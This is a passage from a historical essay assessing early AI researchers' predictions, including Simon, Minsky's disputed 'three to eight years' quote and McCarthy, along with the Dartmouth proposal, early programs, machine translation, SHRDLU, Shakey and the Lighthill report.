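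Simon's excuse is only partly convincing. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, according to *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). If computing speed doubled every two years, an equivalent machine in 1967 would have managed about 6,000, and more chess programmers would not have changed that. In the part of the article he wrote with Toshinori Munakata, Simon argued that knowledge mattered more. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed had only doubled since then. With four or five moves worth considering at each turn, doubling the speed lets the program look at most half of one player's move further ahead. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a qualitative change in its play, so Simon credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge. This helps his excuse, because people could have started adding that knowledge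 earlier, but Deep Blue won with both knowledge and speed.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In his other famous sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote it as a forecast that machines would replace all human labour by 1980. It comes from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay whose title was a question the editors of an anniversary volume had set him. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, describes the essay as Simon's picture of the economy of 1985.

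In the next sentence of the essay, Simon turned from what machines could do to what it would be economical to have them do. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 forms or make two house repairs, while a person can process five forms or make one repair. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 50 forms for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only five, so total output is higher if the person does the repairs. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in manual work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem-solving without a set procedure, and face-to-face services.

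Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level machines. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at all of it. The passage shows that Simon expected people to have jobs in 1985, but machines might still have been able to do all of those jobs at some cost.

In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) projected an average income of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006, or growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. He called automation a "bogeyman" and thought the next generation's economic problems would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". Someone who expected cheap machines to do all human work by 1980 would be unlikely to have forecast such ordinary growth. By "capable" he probably meant that machines could technically do the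 work, whatever the cost.

Langlois thinks the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well, but he is judging its account of how people and machines would divide the work. The sentence about capability was wrong on either reading. Around 1990 Minsky told WGBH that robots still could not learn language, recognise faces, walk or put on clothes as any child does.

### Dates from Minsky and McCarthy

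Minsky's earliest well-known prediction is from 1961, when he was 33: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without seeing it happen, but by saying "may" he had committed himself to little. He made a more surprising claim about hardware in a 1961 panel discussion. He said he doubted it, but thought it possible that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He also said he would bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, answered that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

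In 1967 Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is the firmest of his dated predictions, because he published it himself and hedged little. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997. Judging by his own account of the robots of 1990, the field was nowhere near meeting it.

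In the same WGBH interview, Minsky said he had never tended to think about how long things would take, but his statements of 1961 and 1967 show that he sometimes did. He may have meant that he didn't consider dates when choosing problems, but the remark is also a reason to be cautious about people's memories of their own forecasts after twenty years.

The usual source for John McCarthy's early expectations is Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started the AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to build "a fully intelligent machine" within ten years. Moravec called that aim plausible for its time. He was fourteen in 1963 and reached Stanford years later. He could have heard about the goal from McCarthy, who became his adviser, but Muehlhauser found no statement of it by McCarthy from the time. Muehlhauser did find that McCarthy said in 2006 that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had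 disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". This remark makes it likely that McCarthy was optimistic early on, but it doesn't confirm the ten-year goal.

McCarthy was far more cautious by 1977, when he made his remark about 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. He told the reporter that further progress needed conceptual breakthroughs, and gave a range of five to 500 years. A 1978 article gave the same range for domestic robots, and in 1981 Minsky quoted McCarthy as having said four to 400 years. Because the numbers changed, the estimate seems more like a stock joke than a calculation. Taken literally, the 1977 range ran from 1982 to 2477. Its top was a hundred times its bottom, whereas the top of Good's 1958 range was little more than twice the bottom. McCarthy's range was too wide for a sponsor to plan around, but it reflected how little anyone knows about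 when a new idea will arrive.

### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

The boldest prediction of the period is also the least certain to be genuine. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would educate itself, reaching genius level in a few months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years.

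According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw the article, and issued a letter denouncing it. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, also describes a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser did not have a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that in those days he had believed in McCarthy's range of four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

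Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, had spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also disputed the opening scene, in which Darrach says he hurried down a corridor behind the robot as it rolled along at about four miles an hour, looked in at each open door, and in the fourth room pushed a ramp up to a platform to reach a block. Raphael said the laboratory was switching computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Crevier wrote that the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors.

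Darrach made other mistakes that can be confirmed without a witness. He misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the project's leaders believed the robot, given the right devices and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, and even lay planks across crevices.

None of this proves that Minsky never said the words. The people who disputed the article all came from the laboratories it embarrassed, and a careless reporter can still copy down one sentence correctly. Minsky had a reason to disown a forecast that made him look foolish, but according to Crevier he disowned it at once, years before it could fail, so he was not reacting to a missed deadline. The forecast of three to eight years also fits badly with the "within a generation" he had published three years earlier, since he would have had to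 cut his estimate by about two-thirds or more.

It is sensible to leave the quotation out of any tally of Minsky's forecasts and use the one from 1967, which he signed. Other famous lines that come from the article are doubtful for the same reason, including his supposed remark that the machines might keep people as pets. The "three to eight years" forecast still circulates, for example in a headline in the web series *This week in The History of AI*.

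### Money, publicity and motive

Some researchers admitted that they had reasons to sound confident. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a new fad would again raise romantic hopes and end in disappointment. His admission is good evidence that researchers exaggerated, since he was criticizing his own field. But he named nobody, so it can't show that Simon or Minsky adjusted a particular predicted date to please a sponsor.

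Two years later, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems, senior researchers held a panel discussion on the same worry. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, said that people who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He called the disaster an "AI Winter" and urged his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The term therefore came from inside the field, at a time when caution might have cost researchers money.

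Researchers' promises to their sponsors could be much narrower than the predictions the public read. The proposal behind the Shakey project set a long-range goal, for 1970 to 1980, of automata that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. This was ambitious, but it described a reconnaissance machine rather than one that could read Shakespeare. Sponsors also didn't need to believe that general intelligence would come early. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, and added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Two years later he was running the Pentagon office that became a main source of money for AI research.

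Simon seems to have had another motive. Hans Berliner, a chess player who became a graduate student at Carnegie, wrote an appraisal of him in 2001, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces on its *Herbert Simon* page. Berliner had read about the Carnegie chess program at the time of the 1957 talk, and laughed at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. When he later raised it with Simon, Simon always said that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". If so, the prediction was partly an attempt to bring about the increase in effort it depended on, and would be a poor guide to what Simon privately thought most likely. Yet in 1994, long after the grants of the 1950s had run out, he still insisted that three of the four predictions had come true and admitted a mistake only about chess, which suggests that he had believed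 them. He could have believed them and also wanted to galvanize the field. Berliner was also recalling conversations from decades before, and he misdated the talk to 1956.

Sociologists have asked more generally who is most certain about a technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produced the technical knowledge were often aware of its weak points. People committed to the programme but not involved in that work were the most certain. Outsiders and people who backed a rival technology were less certain.

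The AI founders fit this pattern only in part. Computer scientists outside AI are plausibly the doubting outsiders, since Minsky told WGBH that they were "the worst of our enemies" because they told the public that a computer could only add fast. But Simon and Minsky produced the knowledge, so they should have been among the cautious. The pattern may still hold for Simon if his expertise was in his programs and not in master-level chess, which Berliner knew firsthand and he didn't. His confidence would then have come from not knowing the task well enough. This is a guess from one case, though, and MacKenzie was not studying AI.

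Publicity also affects which predictions people remember. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in the field give no view on how soon human-level machines would come. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon expected slow progress and said so in 1963, when he described machines smarter than people as "a long way in the future", if they ever came, but few people quote him. The famous predictions are therefore a poor sample of what researchers believed, and a 1972 survey of the field found a wide range of opinions.

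## Why did the founders think they knew what was needed?

Simon, Minsky and McCarthy seldom explained how they arrived at the dates they predicted, but they argued in technical papers that they knew roughly what a thinking machine would consist of. They reasoned that a computer can imitate anything people can describe exactly, that intelligence divides into parts, and that the first programs already demonstrated some of those parts. They also tended to assume, with less argument, that chess draws on the core of intelligence and that whatever is hard for people is also hard for machines.

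### Imitating anything that people can describe

The most general argument needs only two premises:

1. A computer with enough time and memory can carry out any process that someone can describe exactly.
2. Thinking is a process that someone could, in principle, describe exactly.
3. Therefore a computer with enough time and memory can imitate thinking.

Turing had defended the first premise in 1950. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) relied on it in stating that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. The second premise was the proposal's conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every aspect of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

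Nobody has refuted either premise, but the conclusion leaves "enough" undefined, and a designer needs to know how much that is. A complete search of checkers is as easy to describe as one of chess, but Samuel calculated that a machine examining three move choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries to finish the checkers search. To estimate what a thinking machine would require, the founders also had to assume, without proof, that the description of thinking is short enough to write and quick enough to run.

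Shannon showed how large the gap can be. Engineers can build any rule that turns *n* on–off inputs into one on–off output from switches, but the average rule needs about 2ⁿ/*n* contacts. That is about a hundred contacts for ten inputs and more than 22 trillion for fifty. Minsky called this a "disaster", but noted that it doesn't usually happen when people build interesting machines, presumably because they combine functions that have already proved useful. How many parts it takes to imitate thought therefore depends on whether thought has this kind of convenient structure, and the universality argument doesn't show whether it does.

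The Dartmouth proposers knew they lacked a complete "theory of the size of a calculation". They put it on their research list, and Shannon and McCarthy had only partial results. The proposers conceded that the computers of the time might be too slow or too small for many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of those machines. They gave no calculation to support this.

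The founders had no exact description of human thought. They speculated that much of it consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples.

### Dividing intelligence into parts

The proposal was for ten men to work for two months, which is less than two person-years. Turing had estimated that programming a machine to play the imitation game would take about 2,700 person-years. But the proposers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems, not a thinking machine.

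The figures also seem to have come from the format of the event. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled hearing of a successful summer study on a defence topic at RAND and thinking that several people working full time on AI for a summer might make similar progress. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, a forum version of Armstrong and his co-authors' analysis, compared the plan to an industrial project estimate. They suspected that such estimates usually start from the deadline and budget, when they should start from the work's scope and risks. McCarthy's recollection fits this suspicion, since two months is about the length of a university summer.

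The proposal listed seven topics: computers and how to program them, language, networks of artificial neurons, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. In 1961 Minsky instead divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. A machine can solve a well-defined problem by searching through every possible answer, but this takes far too long, and most of the other parts shorten the search. The machine uses pattern recognition to choose methods that suit the problem, and learning to favor what worked before. Planning breaks one long search into several short ones. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, a search may take 10²⁰ trials, but four well-chosen intermediate goals cut it to five searches of four steps each, or 50,000 trials. Induction, the most ambitious part, would let a machine form general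 statements about things it had not yet met.

Minsky's list could show what a general machine required only if it was complete. He could have shown that it was with a theory of intelligence that implied those parts, or with a working machine made of them, but he had neither. He called his division "convenient" and warned that the analysis might be controversial. He also asked, "Is there something missing?" He answered that programmers would sooner or later build programs of great ability from complex combinations of such devices, and that "intelligence" is little more than a name for performances that people respect but do not understand. If he was right, there was no secret ingredient to look for, but there was also no standard for judging whether the list was complete.

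The lists give reason to doubt that the founders knew what was needed. Language had its own heading in 1955 but not in 1961. Neural networks had a heading in 1955 but only a footnote in 1961, in which Minsky predicted that brain-like networks with little initial structure would never come close to competing with deliberately designed programs at solving problems. He was also unconvinced that gradual, statistical learning should play a central role. The leading general-purpose systems of the 2020s are neural networks that learn this way. Neither list had a heading for everyday knowledge, although by 1968 Minsky was trying to count how many facts common sense requires.

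So the founders' list of what a machine must do was incomplete. Even a complete list would not have been an estimate of what was needed, because someone can know that a machine must learn without knowing how much memory or labour learning will take.

### What the first programs did

The founders' best evidence was their own early programs. These programs did tasks that people have to think about, using only simple operations that anyone could inspect. The founders inferred that thinking is made of such operations and that a more capable machine would need more of them, better organised.

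The Logic Theorist ran on a RAND computer that performed about 15,000 operations per second. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in their original order and let it reuse each theorem it proved. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, though a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The order mattered a great deal. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. Given one helpful theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

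People also do better with hints and when problems come in a sensible order, and the three researchers took this as evidence that the program worked the way people do. They concluded that "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver". They relied heavily on the lack of a rival method. The only other fully specified methods they knew of searched exhaustively, and the main one they had devised would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

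The logician Hao Wang described a rival program in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). It writes a formula with an arrow, assumptions on the left and conclusions on the right, and removes the logical connectives one at a time by fixed rules. For theorem 2.45, "if not (P or Q), then not P", it starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right. Removing a "not" moves what follows it to the other side, so "P or Q" goes to the right and "P" goes to the left. Removing the "or" leaves P on the left, and P and Q on the right. The theorem holds because P is now on both sides. The program needs no guesswork to choose its steps, and for this branch of logic it always reaches an answer.

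The Logic Theorist had spent twelve minutes on theorem 2.45. Wang's program took about three seconds, and it proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which it spent reading input and printing. His IBM 704 was only a few times faster than the computer that ran the Logic Theorist. "There is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife," Wang wrote, adding that Newell and his colleagues had failed to kill it even with the knife.

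Minsky thought some of this was misdirected. He replied that the Logic Theorist's builders cared about how to solve difficult problems in general, and that Wang's method was sure to slow down badly on harder problems because it could not reuse earlier results. This is a fair defence of their research programme, but it doesn't support the inference. They had shown that their set of processes was *sufficient* for some easy logic. Wang showed that easy logic doesn't need anything like human problem-solving, so success at it was weak evidence about what human problem-solving needs.

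GPS was meant to address the worry about narrowness by keeping its problem-solving method separate from the subject matter. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the vision behind it, a single program that could solve any problem given a suitable description, as "grandiose". Much of the work lay in writing that description. For each subject, somebody had to choose the objects, the rules, the kinds of difference to look for and the rules that reduce each kind. The general part of the program could be small because a person had already done this part of the thinking. Minsky pointed out that the program's success would depend on how specific a table of differences and methods people could give it.

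Samuel wrote that the learning principles in his checkers player were, "of course, applicable to many other situations". The program scored a position by adding up measures such as each side's advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked several moves ahead, compared the score it found there with its first score, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. After eight to ten hours of play it could beat Samuel. A simpler version, which mostly stored positions it had already analysed, saved 53,000 of them and became a "better-than-average novice".

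But Samuel had supplied the measures himself, and he had picked checkers partly because it has definite rules and a clear goal. He noted that many economically important problems don't have definite rules. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay masters. He was harsher in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), where he admitted that even players below master level had learned to steer the program into positions it handled very badly. He now considered its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had any essential merit.

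A researcher named Friedberg got a discouraging result at the time when he tried to make a machine write its own programs by reinforcing the individual instructions that appeared in successful ones. One of the tasks was to report whether two stored bits were both 1. According to Minsky, the machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the difficulty of working out which instructions were responsible for a success. Samuel's checkers program could evaluate its progress at every move, but Friedberg's machine got feedback only on whether a whole program had worked. Anyone who generalised from checkers was assuming that other tasks would give equally frequent feedback.

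### Chess as a test of general intelligence

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled long afterward that the first generation expected to find the great principles of intelligence in chess as easily as anywhere. Newell and colleagues wrote something close to this at the time, in 1958. They expected the program that a person uses to solve mathematical problems to be similar in many respects to the one that person uses to choose a chess move. As evidence they cited the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose studies of chess players had found hierarchies of problems and subproblems much like those in the Logic Theorist.

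The argument for using chess as a proxy was roughly that people need general intelligence to play chess well, so a machine that plays well will need it too, and its builders can then apply what they have learned to everything else. The step from people to machines failed. Even if people do need general intelligence to play chess well, that may not help in estimating what a machine needs.

In 1961, Minsky had given a reason to doubt this step, although he didn't draw the conclusion. He wrote that a program that judged positions only by the value of the pieces would play a "devastating game" if it could explore every continuation to about twenty levels. The largest computers of the time could explore about six. Strong chess might therefore come from a great deal of computing and almost no understanding. Deep Blue won with both speed and chess knowledge, but neither enabled it to do anything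 else.

### Are hard tasks hard for machines?

By 1955 computers were doing long calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do. If a machine could do those, it seemed that it should soon be able to do what every child does, such as understanding a sentence or recognising a cup. Armstrong and colleagues think this intuition gave the founders much of their confidence. They see no reason why anyone at the time should have suspected that parsing English was much harder than what computers could already do.

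The founders wrongly assumed that the harder a task is for people, the harder it is for machines. Armstrong and his co-authors define Moravec's paradox as the principle that high-level reasoning takes very little computation, while low-level sensing and movement take enormous amounts. Moravec's estimate of the computing speed needed to match a single retina is nearly 70,000 times the speed of the computer that ran the Logic Theorist. The comparison is rough, because the two speeds measure different kinds of operation and the Logic Theorist could do only beginner-level logic.

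A common explanation is that how hard a task feels is a poor measure of how much computation it takes. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without noticing the work, whereas formal logic is recent and people have to do it consciously. Good came close to this idea in his 1962 argument about the small lizard.

The early designs mostly left out sensory and motor skills. Turing excluded eyes and legs, along with the storage he thought served vision. Newell and his colleagues wrote that their theory "avoids most questions of sensory and motor activities". This was a sensible way to start, and a machine that only converses may not need eyes. But it was risky to assume that the rest of intelligence could be separated from these skills, or that somebody could easily add them later.

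The paradox also has limits as a guide, and the short form people often give it, "everything easy is hard, everything hard is easy", is too simple. Multiplying large numbers and discovering important theorems are both hard for people, yet computers could multiply from the start and took decades to contribute much to mathematics. Understanding English was difficult to program, although it is not mainly a matter of sensing or moving. In the early decades, a better predictor of how hard a task would be for computers was whether anyone could write down the rules for doing it.

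### Was the Dartmouth plan reasonable in 1955?

The summer of 1956 was not much of a test of what ten people could achieve together in two months, because they never worked together for that long. McCarthy recalled that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500, which came in December, after most people had made firm summer plans. Some of those invited never came, and most of the others stayed only briefly. There was "no real joint work". Only Samuel and the Logic Theorist's builders had results from working programs.

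Armstrong and his two co-authors assess the plan by how it would have looked to someone who didn't know what came next, and they find it surprisingly good. The proposers had built computers, written programs or founded branches of theory, so they knew from experience what machines could do. They had broken the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. They also had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models and then improving the models, and logic and information theory had recently made great progress. Armstrong and his co-authors think an impartial observer could have agreed with the proposers on this evidence, but they also judge that the proposal turned out to be very wrong about how hard its tasks were.

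This is a persuasive defence of trying but a weaker defence of the proposers' confidence, because their experience came from problems that people had already stated exactly. They could not learn from it how hard it would be to state other problems exactly. Armstrong and his co-authors identify much the same mistake when they write that the group understood certain concepts informally, captured part of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed that the rest would follow.

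Armstrong and his co-authors also list doubts that anyone could have raised at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out that the human mind is subtle. The early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems, with much harder ones to follow. Computers also had very little memory. The IBM 701, which the proposer Nathaniel Rochester had helped design, had 73,728 bits, so anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent also had to think that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and his co-authors say this view was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right in 1955. But five years earlier Turing had published an estimate of a billion digits, more than 13,000 times what the 701 could hold.

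## Did success on small problems say anything about large ones?

By the mid-1960s, programs could prove elementary theorems, play checkers and translate a few chosen sentences. Their builders expected to extend the same methods to harder problems. But as problems got larger, the number of possible combinations grew too quickly to search, a difficulty known as the combinatorial explosion.

### How quickly search grows

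A problem with *b* choices at each of *d* steps has *b*ᵈ possible paths. A toy puzzle with three choices per step and a five-step solution has 3⁵ = 243 paths, and a computer that tries a thousand paths a second can try them all in a quarter of a second. A more realistic task might have twenty choices per step and take fifteen steps. It would have 20¹⁵ paths, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁹, and the same computer would need about a billion years to try them all.

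How much a heuristic helps depends on how many choices it leaves. If it leaves three of the twenty at each step, the fifteen-step search has about 14 million paths and takes four hours. If it leaves five, the search has about 30 billion paths and takes almost a year. On a five-step problem, the better heuristic takes a quarter of a second and the worse one three seconds, a difference that somebody watching a demonstration would hardly care about. A small demonstration can therefore show that a heuristic works without showing whether it is good enough for a large problem.

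The founders knew about this combinatorial explosion. In his 1961 survey, Minsky gave 10¹²⁰ move choices for a complete search of chess and about 10⁴⁰ for checkers, and wrote that nobody could expect better hardware alone to solve such problems. He expected heuristics to contain the explosion, especially planning with intermediate goals. In his twenty-step example, planning reduces the search so much that a program could fail a million times to find useful goals and still do billions of times less searching than it would without planning. He also warned that simple designs built on a single idea "will fail, rather sharply, for some modest level of problem difficulty". But he had no evidence that a program could find good intermediate goals by itself on hard problems.

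### Machine translation

Machine translation was the first large test of whether success on a small problem would carry over to a large one. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the demonstration was on the front pages of major American newspapers the next day and led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

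Funding for machine translation then grew. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had probably been the only person working on it more than half-time in mid-1952. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that in 1952 the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worked on the subject worldwide and spent about $10,000 a year. By 1958 there were 200 to 250, who spent about $3 million. He thought the early progress was real but had created an illusion. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few left were very hard.

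His best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. A reader picks the enclosure at once, knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The translation programs of the time had dictionaries and grammar rules, but no information about the sizes of things.

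Looking at more of the surrounding text would not have helped. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

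When he put this to colleagues, they usually asked why they couldn't simply give the machine the knowledge. He replied that this would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he accepted that people infer such facts instead of storing them, and that a machine might conceivably do the same. A finite store of facts with rules of inference could then be enough. His stronger point was that nobody yet had a serious proposal for such a machine.

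That supports a forecast about the next decade or so. But Bar-Hillel claimed to have almost proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". This was wrong, and current language models handle his example of the box and the pen correctly.

Bar-Hillel also showed how a measure of progress can mislead. Multiplying together the possible meanings of each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three meanings for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, so the program seems to have done more than 99 per cent of the job. But the last four words may need knowledge of the world, and the program may have no method for handling them. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from earlier writers.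 He wrote that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and that a few per cent would always be out of reach.

Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of this critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the hope of full automation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) issued a negative finding in 1966 that ended American government funding for machine translation.

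Twelve years and many millions of dollars after the demonstration, the 250-word program had turned out to be almost no guide to translating ordinary text. ALPAC's finding could not show whether the methods were wrong or just needed more money. Bar-Hillel had not wanted the work to end and had recommended an easier goal. The machine would list alternative translations for anything it could not resolve, and a human editor would choose among them. He thought commercial translation centres could work this way within a few years.

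### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "fallacy of the successful first step", now usually called the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to treat success on a simple case as the first step on a continuous path to the full goal. Dreyfus thought the whole field had followed this pattern, with early success on simple tasks, then great expectations, then failure on complicated ones.

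One of Dreyfus's examples was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. It cut each sentence at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and tried to form equations from them. If it couldn't solve the equations, it cut the sentences differently and tried again. It could handle ambiguous sentences only because the right reading had to produce solvable equations, and ordinary conversation has no such check. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", STUDENT would multiply "the number of" by "I went to the movies". Bobrow admitted that he was far from a program that understood most English, but he called his system "a first step toward natural language communication with computers". Dreyfus wrote that no more sophisticated version had appeared in the five years since.

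Ross Quillian's program for storing the meanings of words linked each word to the words that defined it in one large network. Quillian hoped that after a few definitions the program could read new ones by itself, but he gave this up as too difficult after two years. The network held only fifty or sixty words, and definitions of 850 would have overflowed the main memory of any computer of the time. Dreyfus asked whether the stored data grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, and found no answer. Minsky had conceded that nobody knew how well the method would work with more knowledge.

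These two cases suggest when it is reasonable to extrapolate from a prototype. The large problem has to share whatever made the small one easy. For STUDENT that was equations, which are no longer available once the subject isn't algebra. Somebody also has to measure how the required resources grow with the size of the problem, preferably at several sizes, which nobody had done for Quillian's network. If both conditions hold, success on a small problem is good evidence about somewhat larger ones, but weaker evidence about problems a thousand times larger.

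Pointing out the fallacy does not prove that the path is blocked. Oettinger, who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's book, noted that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it could also be a normal part of overcoming enormous difficulties. Dreyfus also expected a barrier because of his views on the nature of human understanding, which did not depend on the record of early programs.

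### Toy worlds and a real robot

Around 1970 many researchers deliberately worked in simplified worlds. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), Minsky and Papert named the "blocks world", a table top with simple solid shapes on it, as one of their laboratory's two main settings for experiments. They considered it better suited than puzzles and games to studying vision, language and common sense.

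The most admired program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. It held typed conversations about a simulated table top, carried out orders to stack blocks, queried impossible or ambiguous orders, and answered questions about what was on the table or had been there earlier. It could use its complete description of this tiny world to interpret a sentence. For example, an order to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box has two readings, and the program could choose between them by checking whether the pyramid was already on a block or whether there was a block in the box.

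James Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, praised Winograd's thesis as exceptional but doubted that anyone could extend the method far. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table top. The table top was small enough for the program to settle ambiguities by proving theorems about it. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent this in a much wider world.

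Later accounts mostly agree with him. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Crevier's judgement that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s proved useful only for carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. He also quotes Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. When Hillis joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the new methods didn't seem to work on larger problems. An experiment that enlarged SHRDLU's world step by step and measured how much slower or less accurate the program became would be better evidence than a historian's summary and a participant's memory.

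Shakey, the robot that *Life* had described extravagantly, worked in physical rooms, although its builders at the Stanford Research Institute had simplified those too. It had wheels and a television camera and moved among large, plain blocks. When an operator gave it a goal, such as pushing a block to another place, it planned a sequence of moves and then tried to carry them out. Seeing was much harder than planning. Lighthill wrote that robots in general needed a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes against a clean background.

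Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist who wrote a reply for the same volume as Lighthill's report, thought this kind of trouble was a good reason to build robots. People who type in a description of a scene have already done most of the work of seeing it. He wrote that researchers did not realise how messy real images are, or how much processing they need, until they connected cameras to computers. On this view, researchers learned from the robots' failures that vision in a general machine would take much more than they had assumed.

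Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, members of the group that built Shakey, also devised a general search method, now called A*, for finding the shortest route between two points. For each partial route, the program adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the method always finds a shortest route. A* is still widely used, but it doesn't prevent the combinatorial explosion, because a program with poor estimates still has to explore a huge number of routes.

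### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, was receiving more and more applications for money for AI. It asked Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for practical jobs, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical.
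- **B, building robots:** machines that mimic human abilities without doing useful work. Lighthill included programs like SHRDLU, and treated the category as a "bridge" between the other two.
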